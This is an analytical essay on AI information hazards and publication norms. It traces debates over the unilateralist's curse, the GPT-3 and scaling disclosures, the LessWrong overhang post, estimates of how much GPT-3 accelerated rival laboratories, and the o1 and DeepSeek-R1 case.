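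They offered two replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Earlier societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may need less of a push than they did in Galileo's time.

The 2013 draft also acknowledged that the principle could help already powerful groups, such as a criminal cartel, stick together. The same worry applies to AI companies. If employees defer to their colleagues about what to reveal, the company's secrets are less likely to get out, whether keeping them protects the public or only the company.

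Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but thought that institutions often correct individual mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch them. The curse matters most where society has no such safeguards, as with small risks of disaster, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fit all three categories. Published information also lacks a later safeguard, because nobody can recall it if it proves harmful.

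### Which case fits talk about scaling?

An unpublished training method fits the original curse well, because a limited number of people know it, any of them can release it, and nobody can take it back. Davis suggested that voting on a forum could act as a check, because readers would quickly bury a harmful post. Readers replied that the votes come after publication, which is too late for some kinds of harm. An expert who sees a danger that others have missed may also have to explain it to win the vote.

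Simply saying that scaling works fits the model less well, because the model assumes that the first disclosure does all the damage and later ones add none. One forum post on scaling will persuade few people, and a hundred more may each persuade a few others, so no single speaker decides the outcome. If only the people who fear AGI keep quiet, the public will still hear about scaling, mostly from people who aren't worried about it.

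Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are closer to the veto case. No one has formal power to stop a researcher from posting a forecast, but disapproval from colleagues can have much the same effect. One writer in this community recalled being discouraged from publishing an estimate of when AI would be developed, on the grounds that a real conversation about it would bring AI sooner. Such an objection takes almost no effort to make, and nobody can easily measure what readers lose when the author gives in. Someone less considerate may still publish a similar estimate, so the veto is incomplete. But it can suppress an argument that only one person was going to make, and it works best on authors who care most about avoiding harm.

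### Deferring to other people's fears

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis proposed that AI safety researchers should not share information that is exfohazardous (dangerous if it spreads) according to other people's models of AI risk, even if they disagree with those models. Researchers have very different ideas about how AGI might come about, so a remark that seems trivial to one may seem dangerous to another. Somebody's model is presumably close to the truth, but nobody knows whose. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, either a truly dangerous idea will leak, or people will stop confiding in anyone who thinks differently.

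Ruthenis saw that a strict version of the rule would be absurd, because if a stranger told you that birds are an exfohazard, you could never mention birds again. The rule therefore has an exception for anything a person already knew or later discovers through their own work. With this exception, telling somebody a secret is mostly safe, because it does not make them more likely to spread it. Ruthenis admitted that hearing a secret might steer someone's research, so that they rediscover the idea and wrongly believe they found it unaided. One reader suggested a sliding scale, in which a person who would have made the discovery a week later owes only a week's silence.

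Another reader thought the policy was terrible. If Alice describes her own research and Bob thinks it dangerous, the reader saw no reason for a listener who wants to discuss it to defer to Bob. The reader added that somebody thinks nearly everything is exfohazardous. Read this way, the policy would give the most worried person in the field a veto over everyone else. With eleven people, only 15% of useful disclosures would survive, and with fifty, almost none would.

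Ruthenis replied that the rule was narrower than this. The duty of silence arises only when the person who passed on the information considers it dangerous, so Bob has no say over what Alice tells people about her own work. That makes the rule much like ordinary confidentiality, though it places an extra demand on a listener who thinks the supposed danger is nonsense. The rule restricts people who heard an unpublished result or idea in confidence, but not most public discussion of scaling, since the scaling laws are no secret.

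Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave weight to majority opinion instead of deferring to the most worried person. In 2023 he argued for publishing more about what existing AI systems can and cannot do, including test results and some details of how developers built them. He agreed that small groups should not act alone against the consensus view of a risk, but he believed that most researchers who think about AI safety favoured sharing this information. He thought this might be true even of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources and whom he expected to be among the most sceptical. He would become more doubtful himself if a majority in some relevant community turned out to be opposed.

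This is close to the imagined vote that Bostrom and his co-authors recommended, and it has the same weakness. Christiano was giving his impression, not survey results, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. He also observed that opponents of sharing had mostly not set out their arguments explicitly. Their arguments may have been weak, but people who fear information hazards also have a reason to keep their arguments private, so it is hard to know whether a majority would still have favored sharing after an open debate. Even so, Christiano had a good reply to anyone who thinks a single serious objection should be enough to prevent sharing. A veto makes sense if silence is safe, but he thought that keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do might itself lead to catastrophe.

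## What was said and held back around GPT-3?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers had to decide what to disclose about real models, and they rarely put these decisions to a vote. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It said this was because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

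The delay would have been a poor way to slow AI research, and OpenAI did not present it as one. Unlike a propagandist, who needs a working model, a rival laboratory mainly needs a reason to build its own, and the GPT-2 paper supplied one. Its abstract reported that performance across tasks rose steadily each time the model's size was multiplied, and that even the largest version had not learned all it could from its training text. OpenAI acknowledged that some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

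Academic work on publication had the same focus. In a 2020 paper subtitled "Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?", Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether disclosure helps attackers more than defenders. In computer security, publishing a flaw lets the software's owner repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this reasoning applies well to AI, because a society cannot fix its vulnerability to convincing fake text the way a company patches a program.

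### What was already public

Evidence for scaling was public well before GPT-3. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed that error falls predictably as training data grows, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In 2018 OpenAI published an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson" that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020.

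OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The paper described eight models of different sizes, so readers could see how performance changed with size, and it reported how much computing power training had used. A section on broader impacts covered misuse, bias and energy use, but the paper did not discuss whether it might start a race.

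GPT-3's announcement seemed to attract almost no attention at first, which is partly why Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many researchers had scoffed at the expense of training so large a model for moderate gains on standard tests. The evidence was public, but most of the people who could have used it did not find it convincing.

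### What Gwern argued

Gwern's case for scaling starts with what a model must learn to predict text. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. To improve further, the model has to learn which words go together, then grammar. Humans reach about 0.7 bits. Gwern argued that the gap between a good model and a human must include whatever the model still fails to understand, such as the fact that water in a freezer will freeze or that a dead character cannot speak ten sentences later, and that a model would have to reason to close the gap completely.

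Gwern had long found this argument logically sound but unconvincing, because closing the gap might have taken more text than exists or networks too large for anyone to build. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because its gains had still not tailed off, even though its design was plain and somewhat outdated. Gwern estimated in the essay that a model with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and perhaps $10 million to $100 million, which is a lot for an academic laboratory but little for a government or a large company.

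Gwern wrote in the essay that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but seems to have measured GPT-2 in bits and GPT-3 in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. In the same unit, the loss fell by closer to a quarter. The correction doesn't undermine the case for scaling. Gwern went on to ask what new abilities a further cut of about 30% might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from its cut, and on the corrected figures the further cut would be larger than GPT-3's.

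In the passage that mattered most for information hazards, Gwern argued that Google's AI groups had the chips, money and staff to overtake OpenAI but did not share its belief in scaling. In Gwern's view, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculative research, while DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece, taking inspiration from the brain, and thought its head start in talent and code would protect it. Most other laboratories seemed uninterested, and Chinese companies were hard to assess. Gwern saw OpenAI as betting like a startup on a truth that others had missed. It had little to lose if the bet failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

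Gwern quoted Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, on why neural networks had taken so long to succeed. Sutskever said that the ideas already existed, but that the field lacked data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. If the field lacked conviction, an essay that spread it could speed up AI even without any new technical results. Gwern did not expect this to happen soon, and thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

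The essay was also a warning. In it, Gwern accused AI experts of reassuring the public without any model of how progress happens, and asked readers who were certain AGI was decades away whether they had written down a prediction of anything like GPT-3. Gwern could hardly have made this argument without also giving reasons to believe in scaling.

### The overhang post

On 27 July 2020 Andy Jones posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate about AI risk took place. An overhang here is a period in which people could already build a far more powerful system but haven't realised it. Once someone does, progress can be sudden. Jones feared that GPT-3 would prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

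Jones argued mostly from costs. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger. Jones thought such spending would come as soon as executives stopped treating language models as charming basic research and began to ask how soon they would make a profit.

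Jones also listed possible obstacles. The chips needed to train GPT-3 in a year amounted to about 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. A project a hundred times larger would therefore take about a full quarter's sales, and several companies could not all do this at once. OpenAI also expected its scaling laws to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a measure of total computation. GPT-3 had used 3,640, so a run only three times larger would reach that point. If many companies trained similar models, competition could eliminate the profit that was supposed to justify the spending.

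The post was more useful to an executive than a bare statement that scaling works, because it gave a cost for the next step and compared it with budgets the executive already controlled. It contained no secrets, since every figure came from public sources or rough estimates, so it is a fairly pure example of an attention hazard.

Some readers saw the problem at the time. Gwern's claim about Google's lack of belief appeared in a comment under the post, and one reader questioned whether that comment should get much attention. The reader thought that OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical research group and that the comment amounted to a persuasive essay on why others should compete with OpenAI. Another participant replied that any technology executive would already be asking why a competitor had an ability their own company lacked. This only partly answers the objection, because executives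 could ask that question and still not act. A further comment pointed out that carmakers had been able to see for 15 years that electric cars were the future, and that most had been slow to switch.

In a related exchange, someone asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right not to pursue scale. The reply was yes, but that a company would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the remaining 70% chance of being first to a trillion-dollar technology. On those figures, a company that cared only about expected profit would invest if the chance of success was above 0.1%, and Google's leaders could hardly have been more than 99.9% sure that scaling would fail. If the prize was anywhere near that large, they were probably not making this calculation, and an article that prompted them to make it might have mattered more than one that raised their confidence in scaling from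 50% to 60%.

### Why LessWrong promoted it

LessWrong's moderators "curate" some posts, recommending them to all readers and emailing them to subscribers. The moderator who curated Jones's post praised its many small estimates and Gwern's comment, but said they had worried that promoting the idea of an overhang too heavily might be something like an information hazard, because AI companies might act on the idea and scale up their models drastically without concern for safety. After thinking about it and consulting other people, the moderator concluded that the post added little risk.

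When a reader asked what had settled the matter, the moderator gave three reasons.

The first was that open discussion would help people coordinate if there really was an overhang. The moderator believed the view was already reasonably common in machine learning, so making it slightly rarer would achieve little. But a good summary could create common knowledge, where people who hold a view also know that others hold it.

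The second was that this post paid more attention to safety than similar posts did. If the moderators passed over it, the next popular article about an overhang would probably say less about the dangers.

The third was that curation would mostly send the post to people who already worried about safety. The post had also done well on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, so most of any harm had already happened. Declining to curate it would mainly have hindered the readers who most needed it.

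The third reason is the strongest because it applies to the decision the moderators faced. They could not withdraw the post from the wider internet. Within a day, readers of Slashdot, a general technology site, were discussing it under *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020). But this reason could not have justified publishing the post. Jones had made that decision before the moderators weighed the risk, and popular posts have nearly always spread by the time anyone considers promoting them.

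The claim that the view was already common seems to conflict with Gwern's comment, which the same moderator had recommended. Both could be true if many researchers believed in scaling but the people who approved large budgets did not. In that case, the number of researchers who believed in scaling would be a poor measure of the risk, because the danger was in persuading a handful of executives.

The second reason seems to give the post too much credit. Jones wrote of being worried and mentioned that a system might design better algorithms and hardware. But nearly all of the text is about money, chips and data, so readers who didn't already fear AGI would not have learned from it why they should.

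Even so, this was a careful decision by the standards of the time. The moderator consulted others before acting, then explained the reasons in public, where people could dispute them. A moderator who decided against curating the post would have found it harder to explain why in public, because describing the danger would have drawn attention to the post.

### Did a few years matter?

In August 2020 a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI's work, even if well intentioned, would increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). One person answered that OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible by a different route from DeepMind's, and so was probably bringing AGI closer. The same person admired OpenAI's caution about releases and its cap on investors' profits.

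A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained why it was hard to discuss the question honestly in public. The people who knew most were close to OpenAI and had reason to choose their words carefully. It would be easy to name three of its researchers who were making the world safer, but very awkward to name three who were making it more dangerous. Anyone who wanted to change OpenAI's behaviour might also choose the most persuasive words instead of the most informative ones. Such threads would therefore be more favourable to OpenAI than the participants' private opinions, even without any rule about information hazards.

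The answer also depended on what OpenAI's staff would do if the company disappeared. They might leave the field or do the same work at Google, and these outcomes would have very different effects on the pace of research.

The sharpest disagreement was about what other companies would have done without OpenAI. One participant took Gwern's account at face value and concluded that nobody with enough money would have tried much larger models for years. Another replied that companies did not need a philosophy of intelligence to notice that bigger models worked better. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built its 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG mainly to test some software. This participant expected companies to build larger models step by step as they became profitable, and thought OpenAI's belief had let it skip some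 steps but put it ahead by "at best a handful of years".

The defence of Gwern's position was that scaling research needs enough resources multiplied by fanaticism, so where fanatics are rare, the price has to fall very far before anyone tries. The historical example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the boom in neural networks. A graduate student trained it on two graphics cards that had cost about $500 each. Many companies could have paid for such an experiment years earlier, but their commercial interest in better image recognition had not been enough to make them try.

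The commercial side also had a fair answer to this. It is hard to be fanatical about a technique that hasn't produced results, and by 2020 neural networks had produced plenty. Companies that ignored them when they looked like a failure might still invest once they were working.

Gwern's defender pointed out that in the 86 days since the GPT-3 paper, no one had announced even a model as large as Turing-NLG, apart from Google's GShard, which uses only part of its network at a time and so isn't directly comparable. The other participant thought it wrong to dismiss GShard. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, this was still the situation in late October. The lack of announcements counts against Jones's prediction of huge projects within months, but it is weaker evidence about what companies believed, because a company can work on a large model for a long time before announcing it. By 2022,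 Gwern described both DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritizing scaling.

By this point both sides could accept that silence might delay AGI by a few years, but they disagreed about whether that mattered. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, had long expected AGI around 2028. For someone who agreed with him in 2020, a three-year delay would have added more than a third to the time remaining, compared with 6% for someone who expected AGI in 2070. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for silence, provided that silence can cause the delay.

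The commercial side answered that a two-year gap would affect who built AGI first more than it would affect safety research, so it might be better for OpenAI to build it in 2024 than for someone else to build it in 2026. That judgement depends on trusting OpenAI more than its rivals, and on safety researchers having little use for two extra years.

Another argument was that OpenAI's demonstrations might make AI safer even if they sped up its development. Someone compared the unexplored potential of existing designs to uranium left lying around, which OpenAI was refining in microgram quantities. The worst outcome would be for researchers to solve all the hard problems first and leave the cheap step of scaling up until last, because superhuman AI could then arrive suddenly. Building larger models early and showing them to the public would let people see what was coming, but this helps only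 if somebody uses the warning to prepare.

### Was the paper riskier than the model?

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it offered access through an API, a service that lets customers send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers. It said that sales would help pay for research, that few small companies could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service.

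For someone worried about acceleration rather than misuse, this arrangement protected the wrong thing. The weights would have given a rival one finished model, while the paper gave every rival the design, the scale and evidence that the trend was holding. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician and founder of cybernetics, made a similar claim about the atomic bomb in a passage Gwern quotes. He thought the one secret worth keeping was that a bomb could be built, because a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

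Wiener's point applies less neatly to GPT-3. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, but readers of the GPT-3 paper could honestly disagree about whether it showed anything important, and most early readers were unimpressed. They changed their minds after they could use the model. Gwern recalls that by the end of 2020, samples from the API had been amazing people for months and researchers were explaining that the result had been obvious all along. Standard tests had largely failed to show how flexible the model was, but anyone could see it after using the model for a few minutes.

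In the overhang discussion, one participant found OpenAI's decision to launch the API more puzzling than anything that had been written about it. The launch gave everybody, including competitors, compelling evidence. Perhaps OpenAI had not expected such a strong reaction or wanted to show investors how it would make money. The paper showed specialists how to proceed, and the API persuaded a much larger audience that it was worth doing. Withholding only one would still have left rivals with a good deal of useful information, though how much either actually influenced them is a separate question.

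### EleutherAI's choices

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights led some volunteers to try to build an open equivalent. Connor Leahy, who had held back his own replication of GPT-2 in 2019, helped found EleutherAI for this purpose in July 2020. The group published the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of that year, and models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters in 2021.

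In a June 2021 essay, Leahy argued for releasing models because much safety research requires direct access to their weights, since a researcher who can only send text to an API cannot examine what happens inside the network. Without open models, only the staff of a few companies could do this work. He also thought that withholding such a model from the public would do little to stop well-funded organisations, which could already train their own.

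Leahy did not think every model should be released. If EleutherAI somehow obtained one with a quadrillion parameters, it would keep the model private, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the example shows that he accepted some limit but gives little indication of where it should lie.

The argument about well-funded organisations is persuasive for the weights, since Google had no use for a 6-billion-parameter model as a shortcut to a larger one, but it is less persuasive for the other things the group published. When Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters in 2021, they took much of their training text from the Pile. They could have collected the text themselves, so the Pile may have saved them only some time and labour, but they evidently found it worth using.

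EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, far short of the original goal. Its size could reflect caution or a shortage of chips. EleutherAI was a volunteer group that depended on donated hardware, and training a model of GPT-3's size on the same amount of text would have required almost nine times as much computing power.

### Cotra's draft forecast

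A request for discretion can also be mistaken for a worry about information hazards. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shared a long draft report on when AI might transform the world. It estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system capable of this, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. The median estimate was around 2050.

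Cotra asked readers not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on social media. She explained that the numbers were still changing, that the report might contain errors, and that its conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's official view. She said nothing about speeding up AI. She also posted the link on LessWrong, where anyone could open it, and invited comments.

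Her request is therefore poor evidence that forecasters were hiding their timelines for fear of starting a race. It may still have limited who saw the forecast. People who followed AI safety closely could read and criticise the whole argument, but a journalist or an official was less likely to come across the headline date.

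## Did publicity about GPT-3 speed up other laboratories?

In August 2020, people arguing about whether OpenAI had hurried its rivals had little evidence, because the rivals had announced almost nothing. Two years later, Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, could examine what those rivals had since built. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), he estimated that GPT-3 had brought forward work on scaling language models at DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Much of this estimate rests on his judgement.

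### How Cottier chose and studied the models

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned to predict text, used all its parameters on every input, and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. He searched a public database for candidates and added others that experts mentioned. He ranked them by how closely they resembled GPT-3, whether their developers had set out to copy it, and how much GPT-3 seemed to have influenced them. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and seven met his definition. The other two, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-α, were weaker, and he included them as apparent failures to reach GPT-3's level.

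This was a sensible way to study how a technology spreads, but a poor test of whether publicity causes imitation. The sample would leave out a company that read about GPT-3 and carried on as before, and it was more likely to include a model clearly influenced by GPT-3.

The project took about 500 hours. Cottier relied on papers, code repositories and conversations with about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He mostly failed to get information from the people who had built the nine models, though he heard from developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, Gopher and BLOOM, an open model from an international collaboration. Cottier warned in a note to his database that it was incomplete and that its sources were not always the most reliable available. Release dates and model sizes mostly came from published documents. The costs, delays and speed-ups are his own estimates, and some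 of their intervals span a factor of ten.

### What held the rivals back

No other company announced a GPT-3-like model until May 2021, when Naver, a South Korean internet company, presented HyperCLOVA. But DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, in November and December 2020 and didn't publish it for a year. So when Gwern noted in late October 2020 that nobody had announced a bigger model, DeepMind was about to start training one. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

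Computing power was the main obstacle for most groups. It cost developers of GPT-3-like models roughly $1 million to $10 million, and Cottier estimated that it made up 87% (64% to 98%) of their combined spending on computing and salaries. EleutherAI seems to have stopped at 20 billion parameters because chips were scarce and the company that lent it hardware had a limited budget. One of the project's main contributors estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the skills to build a full replica. These volunteers had believed in scaling from the start, so more publicity could have done little for them, except perhaps to attract a richer sponsor.

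According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not grasped how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably larger models would improve. Gwern had made a similar argument in 2020, but Cottier also asked a few people who had worked at the two companies.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the largest "accelerating factor", ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. By an accelerating factor he meant something that made a project easier or more likely but was not strictly necessary. Chips were necessary, so he left them off this list, and the ranking does not mean that publicity mattered more than chips. He defined publicity broadly, as attention to something combined with a belief that it is promising.

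Technical disclosures helped the weaker groups more than the leaders. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (range 1 to 6), and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (range 1 to 6). The leading developers already had their own code, and he was 90% confident that training code published a year or more after a model would speed up their later releases by no more than a month. If this is right, knowing that scaling worked helped DeepMind more than the code OpenAI withheld would have.

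### Where the numbers come from

Cottier first asked when people would have expected a model like GPT-3, and concluded that it came 11 months early (5 to 17 months). That figure is a weighted average of three estimates:

| Method | Expected delay after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Extend the trend for unusually expensive models | 2 months | 50% |
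| Use one researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% |

The first method's results ranged from 9 to 75 months, depending on which earlier models he included. For the second, he noticed that language models had often used ten times as much computing power as the trend predicted, and by that standard GPT-3 was barely early. The two methods give answers on opposite sides of the final interval, so the interval is too narrow to show how much they disagree.

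It is also too narrow for statistical reasons. Cottier gave each estimate a margin of ten months either way, which was the standard deviation of his trend extrapolations once he had set aside the 75-month result. In a normal distribution, one standard deviation either way covers about 68% of cases, and covering 90% would take about 16 months. He then combined the three estimates as if their errors were independent, which shrinks the margin:

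√((0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²) ≈ 6 months

But the first two methods use the same data, and Cottier acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider. If all three errors were perfectly correlated, the margin would stay at ten months, and the interval would run from 1 to 21 months.

Cottier reached his estimate of a six-month speed-up at DeepMind and Google by adjusting this 11-month figure, without using a formula. He lowered it partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise, and partly because leading companies had been getting more interested in language models since about 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had been planning.

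Cottier's estimate is also partly circular. The researcher in the table, who had trained language models at an AI safety laboratory, told Cottier that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early, though it was hard to be sure. Cottier turned this opinion about acceleration into an expected date for GPT-3, used the date to estimate the acceleration, and then cited the same remark again as direct evidence. One person's offhand guess therefore counts twice, although Cottier pointed out the overlap himself and gave the remark only a small weight in the first step.

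Cottier's third estimate was that, if OpenAI had not published its papers, another group would have built a comparable model or discovered the scaling laws within six months (range: 1 to 18 months). He took this number directly from the speed-up estimate, so the match between them is not independent evidence for either.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If GPT-3 sped up Gopher by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have taken about 13 months. Someone could have got there in six only if another company had beaten DeepMind, DeepMind had matched GPT-3 with an earlier model, or someone had found the scaling laws without yet building a model that large. Thirteen months is still well within the interval, but it suggests that the central estimate is too low.

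### Had DeepMind already started?

The best evidence about DeepMind comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there and the Gopher paper's last-named author. Irving told Cottier that people who worked on Gopher began scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, months before the GPT-3 paper. They wanted to use the models in safety research, to test ways of controlling AI that depend on a model communicating well with people. Irving added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

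So GPT-3 did not give DeepMind the idea. Without GPT-3, DeepMind would probably have run a smaller or slower version of a project it had already begun, so a delay of several years is implausible. But Irving's account doesn't support the claim that GPT-3 made no difference to the timing. A few researchers can start a project they find promising, but a training run the size of Gopher's needs approval from people who control many chips. If GPT-3 mainly persuaded those people, one would expect the organisational push.

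Turc thought that somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but could not guess when. Google had the resources before OpenAI did it, but Turc was unsure whether Google would have made it a priority. This fits Cottier's view that Google lacked conviction rather than resources, though Turc may simply not have known Google's plans.

A rival may also have had a similar model nearly ready in May 2020 and held it back because OpenAI had taken the credit. Cottier thought this less than 50% likely, because such a company would probably have improved its model and published within six months, and none did.

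### Paper, demonstrations or leaks?

Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), reports that OpenAI deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper and wrote it to avoid hype. An employee told Shevlane that the delay was one of the things OpenAI could do about the risks of AGI, but that "it's months, it doesn't really count". Cottier guessed that the paper could have come out four months sooner. If the speed-up at rival laboratories was only about six months, a four-month delay was not trivial.

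The quiet approach worked for a while. From the paper's release on 28 May until 11 July, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their peak, which came in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. Their number rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular came from early users who showed the model writing working software. The paper had been public for more than six weeks by then, but people outside OpenAI could now try the model and show others what it did.

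The spike in public interest is weak evidence that the demonstrations, rather than the paper, moved DeepMind and Google. Executives there may have read the paper in May or heard about the model before that. Irving did not specify whether the push came from inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement. Developers at leading laboratories told Cottier informally that information sometimes leaks between companies.

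The dates don't settle the question either. DeepMind began training Gopher more than five months after the paper and more than three months after the surge. Either gap would have given DeepMind enough time to respond, since Meta later completed the whole OPT-175B project in 78 days.

The explanations have different implications for anyone who wants to slow a rival down. If leaks sped up other laboratories, writing a dull paper was pointless. If the paper did, OpenAI should have delayed it for longer or left out the comparison between model sizes. If the demonstrations did, the decision that mattered was giving outsiders access to the model. All three explanations involve a real model with published results or impressive output. People who said that scaling works without such a model to point to would presumably have had a much smaller effect, which Cottier did not try to measure.

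GPT-3 likely sped up at least one major rival, probably by months, but the evidence is too weak to show whether it was closer to two months or twelve.

### A later case: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Cottier thought it 70% likely that the leading developers would publish less in future. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and disclosed much less about it than it had about GPT-3. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They showed that accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for training, and that it also rose as the model reasoned for longer.

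OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever leads to success. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. It also showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Outsiders could therefore learn that the approach worked and that more computing power kept improving it, but they had to guess how OpenAI had implemented it. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning for AI, inferred that OpenAI generated large numbers of artificial reasoning chains and trained on them, but could not tell how OpenAI selected them. Other observers were soon considering four hypotheses about how o1 worked.

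Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME and the December version of o1 solved 79.2%. On the 2025 competition, which took place after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%.

The core of DeepSeek's recipe turned out to be simple. In a preliminary model called R1-Zero, the company started from a language model that it had already trained and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program rewarded correct results, along with a small formatting requirement, and DeepSeek then compared each reward with the average for its group:

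score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of how to reason.

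It is hard to keep a recipe this short secret by leaving it out of an announcement, because rewarding correct answers is an obvious thing to try once a capable team knows that reinforcement learning on reasoning works. OpenAI's curve may have helped in another way, by giving teams a reason to keep paying for more training after a modest first gain.

But DeepSeek already had important parts of the method, and people who knew how to use them, before it saw OpenAI's graphs in September 2024. Its researchers had published the scoring algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, that February, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. One of them, Junxiao Song, had proposed it and also introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper credited o1 with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, but that does not establish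 that the company would have chosen another direction, or moved more slowly, without o1.

Other companies were also close behind. Alibaba released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024. In DeepSeek's comparison, it solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 44.6% for the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September. Several companies had either reacted very quickly or already been working on the idea.

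DeepSeek may have learned from text written by OpenAI's models as well as from OpenAI's announcements. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. The underlying model may still have gained some of its ability from those answers, so R1 does not show what a rival would have achieved from the o1 graphs alone.

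### How fast do rivals catch up?

These cases give three measurements of how long it took a rival to match a published result.

| Published result | Rival's result | Time | What OpenAI had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind finishes training Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | Design, scale and results |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta shares OPT-175B with researchers, May 2022 | 23 months | Design, scale and results |
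| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Scaling curves and the general approach |

OpenAI disclosed far less about o1 than about GPT-3, yet DeepSeek matched o1 much sooner than Meta matched GPT-3. Withholding the method evidently does not guarantee a long lead. Secrecy may still have an effect, though, because o1 was easier to match for other reasons. Meta had to train a very large model from scratch, while DeepSeek added a further stage of training to a model it already had. By 2024 many more companies also had the chips and experience to respond, and most of them were already convinced that large models were worth the money.

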